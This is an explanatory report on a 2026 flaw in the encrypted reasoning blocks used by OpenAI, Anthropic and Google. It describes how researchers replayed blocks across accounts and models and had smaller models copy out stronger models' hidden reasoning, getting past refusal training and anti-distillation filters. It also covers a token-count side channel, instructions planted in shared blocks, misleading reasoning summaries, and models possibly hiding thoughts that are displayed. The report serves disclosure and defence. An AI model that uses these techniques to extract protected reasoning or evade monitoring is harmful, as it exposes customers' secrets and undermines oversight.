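# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google patched the 2026 flaw in encrypted AI reasoning, and whether smaller models stayed exposed

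## What are encrypted reasoning blocks, and why do providers send them to customers?

An encrypted reasoning block contains a model's private reasoning in scrambled form. The AI company returns it to the customer whose request produced it, who cannot read it but sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all use these blocks in their APIs, the interfaces through which other people's software calls a model. Anthropic calls them "thinking blocks" and Google calls them "thought signatures". In 2026 researchers found that a smaller, cheaper model would accept blocks from a stronger model made by the same company and could write out their contents. The companies moved to patch this flaw in the second half of the year.

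### Reasoning, summary and answer

A reasoning model writes step-by-step text, called its reasoning or chain of thought, before it answers. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the intermediate results and drops what fails. Providers count this text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and charge for it even though the customer never sees it. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), a request for a joke took up 10 tokens and the response 148, of which 128 were reasoning. On harder tasks, the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's current documentation.

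Customers can get a summary of the reasoning instead. In one sample from the same documentation, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in six words. The four-sentence summary above the answer describes the model considering a hint of the city's charm, then deciding to be brief. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, a separate model writes Claude's summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. Newer Claude models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. Gemini does too, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

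Raw reasoning can look quite unlike a summary. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered some of it in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) picked out a passage in which GPT-5.5 plans the code for a web page: "Need create components. Need include keyboard support. Need accessible primitives." Reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported that models very often act on factors that their reasoning never mentions.

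### Why providers hide the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, from the start. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user. Reasoning is useful as evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look good, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies. But untrained reasoning may contain things a company would not want customers to see, so OpenAI kept it hidden. The company still holds that monitoring is worth protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

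Anthropic at first showed customers the raw reasoning. It did so as a research preview when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, saying this would make answers easier to check and help researchers spot deception. It also warned that attackers might study the reasoning to find better ways around the model's safeguards. A second risk, which Anthropic called much more speculative, was that a model that learned in training that its thoughts were displayed might start to hide some of them. Anthropic expected both problems to grow as models became more capable. Today no setting in its API returns the raw text. The patches did not settle the separate dispute over whether hiding the reasoning benefits anyone besides the providers.

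The commercial reason is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, for instance to make a small, fast version of a large one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, calls it "adversarial distillation" when an outsider does it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Forum names reasoning as a prime target. A model trained on answers alone has only the results to imitate, while reasoning also contains the steps that led there, including the wrong turns and how the stronger model recovered from them. The Forum also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because a copied model may inherit the original's skills without its safeguards. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it could be true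 regardless.

Reasoning can also contain harmful material, since a model may work through dangerous details before giving a harmless answer or refusing. Even while Anthropic showed raw reasoning, it encrypted passages that touched on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks or child safety, and told the user that the rest of the thought process was unavailable.

Privacy is a weaker motive for hiding the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues point out that reasoning tends to pick up user data, tool results and secrets from the surrounding conversation. Most of that already belongs to the customer, so hiding it from the customer protects little. Hiding it matters more when a developer gives the model confidential instructions in a public application, or when somebody shares a session record with strangers. OpenAI's 2024 list did not mention privacy.

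### One conversation in two requests

Providers send customers the secret reasoning in encrypted form because a model retains so little itself. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a paper on why chat assistants cannot honestly host a number-guessing game, explains that a model therefore has only the transcript to go on, apart from fixed instructions and any reasoning that the system keeps between turns. With a stateless API, the server keeps no record between requests, so the customer has to resend the transcript every time, and any reasoning left out is lost.

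OpenAI's developer guide works through a case in which this matters, a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The customer's program sends the question, along with a description of a weather-lookup tool that the model may call. Customer and provider can both read everything so far.
2. On OpenAI's server the model reasons that it needs the current temperature, and writes a call to the tool with the coordinates of Paris. Only the provider's systems hold the reasoning in readable form.
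3. The server encrypts the reasoning with a key that the customer does not have, and returns the resulting block together with the tool call. It keeps no copy. The customer can read the tool call, and a summary if the program requested one, but the block is a long string of random-looking characters.
4. The customer's program stores the block, runs the lookup and sends a second request, which contains the original question, the block, the tool call and the result (20 °C in the guide). Anyone who obtains the customer's files at this stage obtains the block too, still without the key.
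5. The server decrypts the block in memory, never writing it to disk, and puts the reasoning back into the model's context. The model continues from there and answers that it is about 20 °C in Paris. The server discards the readable copy, and any new reasoning leaves in a new block.

The fourth step is visible on an ordinary computer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool for Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text beside it.

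OpenAI measured a modest improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, when the customer sent the reasoning back. Providers don't treat the blocks as optional when a model is using tools. Google's *Thought Signatures* gives the example of a traveller who wants a taxi if a flight is late. Gemini calls one tool to check the flight and another to book the taxi. Each call comes with its own signature, and the final request must include both. If one is missing, Gemini 3 models return an error. Anthropic also requires customers to pass blocks back, complete and unmodified, until the model has finished a response that involves tools.

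Earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic ignored reasoning from previous turns by default, so a block was no longer used once the model had answered. The GPT-5.6 models and most recent Claude models keep that reasoning in context for the rest of the conversation. A customer running a long coding session may hold hundreds of blocks that are still in use.

### Why the customer carries the block

The server could instead store the reasoning and give the customer a reference number. OpenAI and Google both offer this, and Google describes storage on its servers as optional. Google's stored mode handles the signatures for the customer. The blog API Evangelist (2026) reports that Google keeps stored conversations for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. Panfilov and colleagues give the cost of storage as one reason for the encrypted blocks. It can hardly be the only reason, because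 OpenAI and Google already pay that cost for customers who accept storage.

OpenAI itself gives a firmer reason, which is that some customers forbid storage. Legal or internal rules lead some organisations to buy access under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI does not retain these customers' prompts or responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI switches storage off for them automatically, and it introduced encrypted reasoning so that they could still benefit from earlier reasoning. The customer keeps the only copy of that reasoning, encrypted so that the provider can keep its contents secret.

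This does not explain every block either. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to keep data for 30 days from business customers who used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, yet those models still return encrypted reasoning. When an API expects the customer to store and resend the conversation, the simplest approach is to include the reasoning.

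Customers also switch models mid-task, either to save money or because a safety filter has stopped the first model. In its June 2026 documentation, Google told developers to keep resending the previous model's blocks after a switch, and said its own systems would manage compatibility. Anthropic gives similar advice, and for most of its models a block made on one cloud platform also works on another, so a customer can move from Anthropic's own API to Amazon's and keep the earlier reasoning. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, that without access to the blocks it was impossible to move a conversation between projects or resume it after 30 days.

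Model switching explains why providers made blocks that several models could read, but not why customers hold them, because a server could pass stored reasoning from one model to another. Providers could have restricted each block to a single conversation and a single model. Panfilov and colleagues infer that most chose wide compatibility because it was simpler, but they note that, as of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption.

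### What the encryption proves

From the outside, the blocks look like the product of authenticated encryption. This is a standard technique that does two jobs at once. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and it attaches a short check value, called a tag, that only someone with the key can compute. Suppose the server has a key $K$ and wants to protect a piece of reasoning $M$. It picks a number $N$ that it will not use again with that key, adds any labels $A$ that should stay readable (the name of the model, say, or a version number), and computes

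$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, A, M)$$

where $C$ is the scrambled reasoning and $T$ is the tag. When the customer returns the package, the server uses $K$ to check $T$ against $N$, $A$ and $C$. If they match, it recovers $M$. If anybody has changed a single character of the labels or the scrambled text, they do not match, and the server rejects the package.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested whether a customer could alter these blocks. When he changed any of the encrypted-looking data in a block from OpenAI or Anthropic, the server returned an error. Besides keeping the reasoning secret, this protection stops customers from planting false thoughts that the model would treat as its own. Green also found no true digital signature in the field that Anthropic calls a "signature". The name may be left over from when Claude's reasoning was visible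 and the field only had to authenticate it. Anthropic notes that the field's values became significantly longer from Claude 4 onward.

A valid tag is therefore good evidence that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no evidence that the block is being used where it belongs. The check uses the key, the number, the labels, the scrambled text and the tag. It does not cover who sent the block, which conversation it arrives in or which model is about to read it, unless the provider records those facts when it makes the block and compares them when the block returns. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for letting customers verify what a provider's server has computed, encrypts the reasoning in this way and then separately checks the session, the turn number and the preceding history. When Green sent unaltered blocks from one account into a conversation on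 another, the servers of OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them.

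## What did researchers report between May and August 2026?

### Green's weekend project

Green came across the blocks by accident when he was setting up an AI agent that ran on Claude and got an error message about the signature in a thinking block. Signatures exist to catch tampering, so he guessed that tampering with these blocks must have some security consequence. He spent about twenty hours over a weekend looking for it and published the results on 29 May 2026 in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

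Altering a block always failed, so Green tried replaying unaltered ones. Besides moving blocks between accounts, he sent old ones back out of order within a single conversation and got no error. With OpenAI, he could also give one model's block to a different model. He wrote that the Claude models "got fussy" about that, without giving details. He reported no tests of Gemini.

Green concluded from the replays between accounts that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. If each account had its own key and account B sent in a block that the server had made for account A, the server would check the tag with B's key, find that it did not match and reject the block.

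Neither company's server did so, but this does not quite prove that there was only one key. A server could also keep many keys and use a label on the block to pick the right one, no matter who sent it. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that a block's readable header can include a key ID. The result for customers would be the same, since a block made for one account would still work in any other.

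Green also pointed out that a single, rarely changed key would encrypt everyone's reasoning, including that of customers who had paid for zero data retention. Anyone who stole the key could read any block of reasoning they obtained.

The other reason concerns the single-use number $N$. In Anthropic's blocks this number appeared to be 12 bytes (96 bits) long, which Green thought was probably a bit too short. If a server picks such numbers at random, the chance of at least one repeat among $n$ blocks is roughly

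$$p \approx \frac{n^2}{2^{97}}$$

The chance of a repeat is less than one in a billion for ten billion blocks under one key, and about one in 1,600 for ten trillion. A repeat becomes likely sooner when more customers share a key. In the common encryption schemes that use 12-byte numbers, a repeat can reveal how two messages differ and help an attacker forge others. Green did not report finding a repeat.

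### What the replayed blocks gave away

A server can accept a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect, but a few did. In his clearest example, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. When Green replayed the block in a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number unprompted. The model was evidently reading the reasoning in the block and using it as its own.

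Green had much less success when he asked models to think about secrets without revealing them, then replayed the blocks in new sessions and tried to extract the secrets. The models mostly followed the original instruction. He remained convinced that the right wording would get past it, but he never found that wording, and he published partly so that others could try.

Green did find a way to extract secrets without replay. He used a side channel, meaning information that leaks through by-products such as size or timing. He gave a model a secret it was not supposed to reveal and arranged for the amount of reasoning to depend on the secret, so that the length of the reasoning revealed it one bit at a time. In 80 trials on an eight-bit secret, ten for each bit, he could see the difference in the token counts and even in the reply times. He noted that no change to the encryption would fix this,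 because the leak comes from the reasoning itself.

Green hoped to use the side channel to recover the providers' hidden instructions to their models. He concluded that GPT and Claude have no such instructions when customers use them through the API. When he pressed the models for them, they produced plausible fake ones. He did not test the public chat websites.

### The first replies

Green reported the replays and the side channel to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. He said OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his results. He sent the scripts he had used, "but too late". Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might change its documentation to warn application developers to be more careful.

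Green called Anthropic's decision a fine one, except that it relied on application developers. He took the two replies as permission to publish, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts. He couldn't say exactly what harm would follow if they didn't, but he thought it better to fix flaws before they caused any.

Panfilov and colleagues describe these events less precisely, writing that "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications and citing Green. In Green's post, only Anthropic took that position. OpenAI instead disputed that the behaviour could be reproduced, and Google was not part of the events Green described.

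The problem could have seemed minor from what Green had sent them. He had no reliable way to make a model write out everything in a block, and anyone who wanted to read another customer's reasoning would first have needed that customer's files. Still, his example had moved a private number from one account to another inside a block that neither account holder could read.

### From replay to extraction

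Panfilov and colleagues published their study on 10 August 2026. The next day, Green added a note to the top of *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, saying that a group of European researchers had turned his post into a working attack.

The team had run its tests in early July with the same access as any paying customer. It had no inside help, no view of the providers' servers, and no model weights or encryption keys. The provider's server decrypted each block, as it does in normal use, and a model then wrote out the reasoning in its visible answer.

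Without a key, the researchers had to send every block through the provider's own API and pay for each attempt. They could continue only while the provider kept accepting replayed blocks. A thief with the key could have read stolen blocks privately, and forged new ones, for as long as the key remained in use.

The study sorts the ways in which a block can travel into three kinds of compatibility:

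- **Across sessions.** A customer can reuse a block in a different conversation, or in a different order from the one in which the model produced it. This is handy for someone who wants to edit or shorten a long history. It also lets an attacker place a model's reasoning in a conversation that never happened.
- **Across users.** One customer can replay a block that the provider made for another. A log that somebody has published then becomes readable to strangers, including the parts its owner could not read.
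- **Across models.** A request to one model can include a block that another model produced. Customers who switch models rely on this, but it also allows an attacker to choose which model will read the block.

Providers could have allowed some of these and not others. For example, a block that worked only in its owner's account would have protected published logs from strangers, but would not have stopped customers from extracting reasoning from models they paid to use.

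The researchers tested compatibility among six models from each provider, trying every combination of source and receiving model. They counted a combination as working only if the receiving model visibly responded to the reasoning, so a block that a server accepted and then ignored did not count.

| Provider | Models tested | Who could read whose blocks in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could read blocks from every other, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's |
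| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all six; the three older models could read only their own |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could read blocks from every other |

Excluding models reading their own blocks, 70 of the 90 combinations worked. All six Google models could read one another's blocks, although the researchers found elsewhere that 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to reasoning from the older Gemini 2.5 series. OpenAI's newest generation could read blocks from all its models, presumably so that customers could continue old conversations, but its older models could not read the newest generation's blocks. This restriction offered little protection because the newest generation included a small model, Luna.

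Claude Fable 5 was the only model in the table whose blocks no other model could read, though it could read blocks from the other five Claude models. The study does not explain this exception, and its table does not distinguish between a server that rejects a block and one that silently drops it. Whatever the mechanism, Anthropic's systems were already keeping Fable 5's reasoning from the other Claude models in July, before the study came out.

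The other Claude combinations all worked, which is hard to reconcile with the trouble Green had in May. Some Claude models may have discarded reasoning from earlier turns, which could explain the difference. If so, a server could accept a block that never reached the model, and the outcome would depend on how the customer had sent the block.

### Why smaller models could expose stronger ones

Once the server had decrypted a block, its secrecy depended on what the model handling the request was prepared to write.

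According to Panfilov and colleagues, providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and add filters that look for such requests and for reasoning in the output. The same providers' smaller models, built to be cheap and fast, often had less of this protection but could still read the same blocks.

An attacker could therefore obtain Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning without persuading Opus to disclose it. The researchers asked Opus an ordinary question, saved the block it returned, and gave that block to Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote out its contents. Anyone monitoring Opus for extraction attempts would have seen only the ordinary question. An attacker who found a block in a log published by another customer would not have needed to contact Opus at all.

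Asking a strong model directly for its reasoning can work too, but the attacker then has to overcome both the model's training and the provider's filters at once. The gain from using a smaller model varied by company. With Haiku, one fixed instruction was enough for every block in the study's main accuracy test. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers had to vary their approach from block to block, try repeatedly and get around safeguards meant to prevent distillation. For Google, they used Gemini Robotics 1.6 because it could read blocks from both the 2.5 and 3 series.

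Luna's resistance suggests that a small model is not necessarily an easy target, although it did eventually reveal the reasoning. When many models could read the same block, the secrecy of the reasoning depended on the least protected of them, so training the strongest model further would have achieved little. A provider had to protect every compatible model, including old and specialised ones, or reduce the number of models that could read each block.

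### How accurate was the recovered text?

A smaller model that claims to be copying out reasoning could be summarising it, or making it up. The researchers could not check the copies against the originals, which only the providers hold. They compared lengths instead. Providers report how many reasoning tokens they have billed, so for each block the researchers could calculate

$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the recovered text}}{\text{reasoning tokens reported by the provider}}$$

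A complete copy should give a ratio of about 1, and a summary a much lower one. Different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the researchers sent each recovered text back to the model that had produced the reasoning and used that model's count.

They did this with 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces for each of 17 models, which did not include Fable 5. In an account published by the security company Snyk, where one of them works, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts came within 5% of the reported length.

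Matching lengths rule out short summaries. They also make it unlikely that the smaller model made up the text, since it would have had to hit the right length by chance hundreds of times. But a copy with a wrong number, or with one sentence swapped for another of similar length, would still pass the test. The test also assumes that the providers' token counts are exact.

Other evidence also suggests that the recovered texts are real reasoning. They were about five times as long as the summaries that customers can see. The researchers also decoded public logs from ClawBench, a test in which AI agents carry out everyday web tasks for a made-up person. They found that person's name, street address and other details in the recovered reasoning of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A smaller model that was inventing text is very unlikely to have produced those details.

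According to the Snyk account, the recovered text "can be treated as the original", but in the paper the researchers call the smaller models "fuzzy" decoders and say they could not fully verify every token. Some texts came out in Chinese, Russian or Japanese, and the team could not tell whether the stronger model had reasoned in that language or the smaller one had changed it. It is plausible that the stronger model had, since the conversation was also in that language. The recovered text is good enough to show how a model approached a problem, but claims that rest on a single word need more caution.

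This caution also applies to the study's finding that reasoning summaries can mislead. On a problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning started with the law of cosines and worked through the geometry. In the recovered reasoning, the model identified a known competition problem and stated the answer, 60, before any calculation. A customer who read only the summary could not have known that the model had started from a remembered answer. In another example, the summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning about a probability problem contained no mathematics, only remarks about how to present the answer. The researchers found a considerable number of such cases but did not measure how common they are.

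### What would extraction cost, and what is it worth?

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assume 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per block, or 120 million of each in total. At Haiku's prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input would cost $120 and the output $600.

The $720 covers only the decoding. An attacker without the blocks would also have to pay for the stronger model to produce them. Decoding would also cost more if each block took several attempts, as with Luna. The team spent about $30,000 on API access for the whole study. Even so, $720 is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

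Ten thousand is also a realistic number of examples for distillation. The study cites an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who had no access to hidden reasoning and trained a separate model to reconstruct it from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. They reconstructed the reasoning for 10,000 questions and used it to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when they trained it on the answers alone. The real reasoning would probably help at least as much as the reconstructions did.

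The researchers then tested whether any developer had already trained a model on reasoning of this kind. They gave Kimi K3, an open model from China, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on 30 difficult exam questions and let it continue. On 29 of the 30, Kimi K3's answers shared more wording with Opus's answers than they did without the fragment. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable shift. Prompting Kimi K3 with fragments from Inkling, or Inkling with fragments from Kimi K3, had no statistically significant effect.

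The team calls these results suggestive but says they cannot establish distillation. The results are even weaker evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in the reasoning blocks, because a developer could have collected Claude's visible answers, or its reasoning from the months when Anthropic still displayed it, without decoding any blocks.

### What public logs contained

The clearest harm to ordinary customers came from logs they had published themselves. Developers share records of AI agents at work so others can repeat or learn from an experiment, and these records often still contain the reasoning blocks. The researchers gathered records of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code, models and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks.

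The researchers describe the sessions as coming from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but their breakdown attributes all the blocks to GPT (237,209) and Claude (78,111). The scan therefore provides no evidence of how much Gemini's blocks would have leaked.

An AI model read each recovered text and flagged anything that looked private. It was deliberately over-inclusive and flagged 27,165 blocks of reasoning, many for things like placeholder keys. A second check of 6,950 flagged blocks found real sensitive information in 1,028. Those were 0.3% of all blocks, but they were spread over 328 published sessions, or 4.9% of the total.

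The study then gives several totals for the items themselves. The totals differ because some include benchmark sessions, in which agents work through standard tests, often using the details of invented people. Every total counts an item once, however often it appears. The categories below are sums of the study's more detailed counts.

| Type of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Of those, absent from the visible text |
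|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths and internal web addresses | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The headline figures of 367 personal items and 182 credentials include the benchmark sessions. The total of 912 also includes them, but it is the sum of the first three rows and leaves out "other". The total of 704 excludes the benchmark sessions but includes "other", so it is comparable with 941, not 912.

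Almost half of the 367 personal items came from benchmark sessions, and many of those did not belong to real people. Some may be real, because people running a benchmark can leave their own details in it. The genuine sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 130 names and 30 email addresses. Half of the 704 items were technical identifiers, mostly file or repository paths, which may be embarrassing or useful to an attacker but are seldom secret.

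The final column best shows how much the flaw added. In the genuine sessions, 640 of the 704 items were also in the readable part of the log, where any visitor could have found them. The other 64, including 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords, appeared only in the reasoning. Their owners may have deleted them from the visible text before sharing it, or the model may have brought them in from a memory of earlier work.

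The researchers don't find the small share reassuring, because all 62 API keys would have remained in the blocks even if every developer had removed every secret from the visible text. Careful developers may have been the most likely to expose secrets this way. Secrets often entered the reasoning when a developer asked the model to clean up or anonymise a project, because the model would list the values it had to remove. The developer then published a log that looked clean but contained that list in encrypted form.

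Press reports that the recovered keys were "live" go further than the evidence. The word appears in the paper's description of one example and in the Snyk account. But the check that separated real items from false alarms looked only at their form, such as whether a key had the right prefix and a random-looking body. It was instructed to ignore any sign that a key had expired or been revoked, and to count doubtful cases as real. The study reports no attempt to use the credentials, which would have meant breaking into other people's accounts, and the team deleted them after counting. Some may well have worked, but the paper shows only that they looked like genuine credentials.

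The scan also doesn't show how common such leaks are in general, because the team used the public sessions it could find rather than a random sample. The team expects private logs to hold more secrets, since companies use agents on sensitive work they would never publish, but it did not test any.

Decoded reasoning can also contain harmful information that a model left out of its answer. An attacker can plant an instruction inside a block in a shared log, so that a model follows it when someone else resumes the session.

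Before publishing, the researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They proposed several fixes, including tying each block of encrypted reasoning to the account and conversation it came from. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer make the attack work.

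## How can a reasoning block be tied to where it came from?

A provider can stop replay by recording where each reasoning block came from and checking that record when the block returns, a repair called binding. Panfilov and colleagues propose binding in their study, along with other repairs such as storing the reasoning on the server and training models not to copy it out. They wrote that it was unclear why providers had not already put an account or conversation identifier inside the encrypted package. In an account published by Snyk, they report that tighter checks of this kind largely fixed the flaw. Binding takes very little computing, but customers' programs routinely edit conversations, and a strict check treats a harmless edit like an attack.

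### A worked example

Authenticated encryption already gives each block a tag that only someone with the key can compute. To bind the block, the server includes more facts in the calculation. Leaving out the single-use number, the tag becomes

$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(C, m, a, h)$$

where $\mathrm{MAC}_K$ is the function that computes a tag with the key $K$, $C$ is the scrambled reasoning, $m$ is the model and $a$ is the account. The last item, $h$, is a hash of everything that came before the block: the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and all the earlier messages. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single comma produces a different one.

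When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag, taking $C$ from the block and the other items from the new request. Here $m$ is the model the customer is calling, $a$ is the account whose API key came with the request, and $h$ is the hash of the content before the block. If any of these has changed, the new tag will not match the old one.

Small numbers show the effect. Let $C = 41$, $m = 7$, $a = 23$ and $h = 59$, and let the secret key be the four multipliers 13, 31, 7 and 43. The tag is the last two digits of the total:

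$$13 \times 41 + 31 \times 7 + 7 \times 23 + 43 \times 59 = 3448, \quad \text{so } T = 48$$

Real tags are far longer, and real tag functions do not give away the key as simple sums like this one would.

| What has changed when the block returns | New tag | What checking this item stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 (match) | |
| Encrypted text: 42 instead of 41 | 61 | Altered or invented reasoning |
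| Model: 3 instead of 7 | 24 | Replay into a smaller model |
| Account: 64 instead of 23 | 35 | Replay by a stranger who found the block in a published log |
| Preceding conversation: 12 instead of 59 | 27 | Replay out of order, or in a different or rewritten conversation |

For most of the models that the researchers tested in July 2026, only a change to the encrypted text would have caused a rejection.

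Each check leaves gaps that the others have to fill. Checking the account does not stop customers from decoding their own blocks, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article about the checks it introduced, says that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. Checking the conversation does not stop someone who copies the entire conversation, because the hash is the same. Published logs often contain the entire conversation, so their owners depend mainly on the account check. The model check keeps a strong model's reasoning away from a smaller model, even when the rest of the conversation is copied with it, but it does not affect someone who sends the request to the strong model itself.

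A conversation number would be a weak substitute for the hash. With a stateless API, the server has only what the customer sends, so anyone who copied a block could copy its conversation number too. To pass the hash check, an attacker has to supply the original text, so they cannot rewrite what comes before the block. Anthropic says it checks the history for a similar reason, because a user could otherwise edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside it.

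If the check fails, the provider can either reject the whole request or drop the block and let the model answer without it. A single mismatched tag does not show which item changed. To treat a changed account differently from a changed message, the provider has to store the items as separate labels, protect them all with the tag and compare them one by one.

### Would separate keys have been enough?

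Giving each account its own key has the same effect as including the account in the tag. Either way, customers can still move their own blocks between conversations and models.

The shared key that Green inferred was therefore only part of the problem. A provider can use one key for everybody and still stop replay between accounts if the tag covers the account. Panfilov and colleagues call this the simplest and least resource-intensive fix, since the server stores nothing extra. Separate keys would not help if the server didn't check who sent the block.

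Separate keys do have other advantages. A thief who stole one could read only one customer's blocks, unless the provider derived all the keys from a master key and the thief stole that. Separate keys also make it less likely that a single-use number will repeat under the same key. If a million accounts produced ten trillion blocks in equal shares, giving each account its own key would reduce the chance of any such repeat from about one in 1,600 to about one in 1.6 billion. For providers that keep a shared key, Panfilov and colleagues recommend drawing the numbers from a strong random source and confirming that each one is new before issuing the block.

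### The cost of one edit

Suppose a coding agent has worked through 40 turns and produced one reasoning block in each. If the developer then corrects a typo in the request that opened turn 10, the text preceding blocks 10 to 40 changes, so those 31 blocks fail the check. In general, editing the request that opened turn $k$ invalidates $41 - k$ blocks, and editing the standing instructions invalidates all 40. If each block held 2,000 tokens, the model would lose 62,000 tokens of its earlier reasoning when the typo was corrected.

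Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains how to recover from the error. The developer can remove the reasoning block named in the error message, along with every later one, and carry on. Resending the same request does not help, and neither does fixing the program that made the edit if the edit is still in the stored history. Removing the blocks leaves the messages, tool results and answers in place, so the model still has a record of what it did, but not of why. It may have to redo some of that reasoning, and Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens a model writes.

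Even before binding, editing the early part of a conversation made the next request slower and more expensive. Providers save the processed beginning of a conversation to avoid processing it again for each request. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, changing the standing instructions or switching models means processing everything again. The model still receives its old reasoning after such a change.

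### Which ordinary practices conflict with binding?

**Compaction** replaces the older part of a long session with a summary when the session exceeds what a model can take in. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, this shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. If the summary replaces everything, no old blocks remain to fail the check, as OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models, points out in its guide to Claude Fable 5.1. But many programs summarise only the older turns and keep the recent ones word for word. If the 40-turn session became a summary of turns 1 to 30 followed by the original turns 31 to 40, the last ten blocks would all fail, even though those turns were unchanged.

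The provider can avoid this by shortening the conversation on its own server. When Anthropic's server clears old tool results, the customer still resends the full history, so the text before each block doesn't change. The server can also summarize the conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that does this once the conversation passes a set length, 150,000 tokens by default, and then ignores everything before the summary. Developers can supply their own instructions for the summary, but they have to rebuild any compaction system they had already written, and they come to rely on one company's method.

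**Changing tools and instructions.** Tool descriptions come before every message in a request, so a developer who adds a tool at turn 20 changes what preceded all the existing blocks. Temporary reminders can also make a block fail. If a program inserts a note for one turn (such as "the user cannot see that output") and deletes it before the next, the block from that turn fails because it was made with the note in place. The remedy for both problems is to add to the conversation without changing what is already there. A new tool goes in a new message, and an expired reminder stays in the stored history while the server stops showing it to the model.

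**Branching.** Developers often return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently. A simple branch like this should still work if each block is tied to the complete transcript before it, although Panfilov and colleagues write that it would break. If a developer goes back to the end of turn 20, the first 20 blocks still have exactly the same text before them. Moving a block from one branch to the other would fail. Branching itself would also fail if the provider gave each branch a new conversation number and required the old blocks to match it.

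**Switching models.** The study suggests rejecting any block that comes from a different model version. Applied strictly, this would remove a model's reasoning whenever a customer switched to a cheaper model or upgraded to a new one. A less disruptive rule lets stronger models read blocks from weaker ones, but not the reverse. Claude Fable 5 already worked this way with the other Claude models in July, and Anthropic's current documentation describes similar rules. Customers still lose the reasoning when they switch to a weaker model to save money, or when a safety filter stops a request and it moves to another model. If they leave the blocks in the history, the original model can read them again when they switch back.

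### A looser kind of binding

To make room for such edits, Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block only to its account, its session and the block just before it. In slightly simplified notation, the label on block $n+1$ is

$$A_{n+1} = H\big(a \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(R_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1\big)$$

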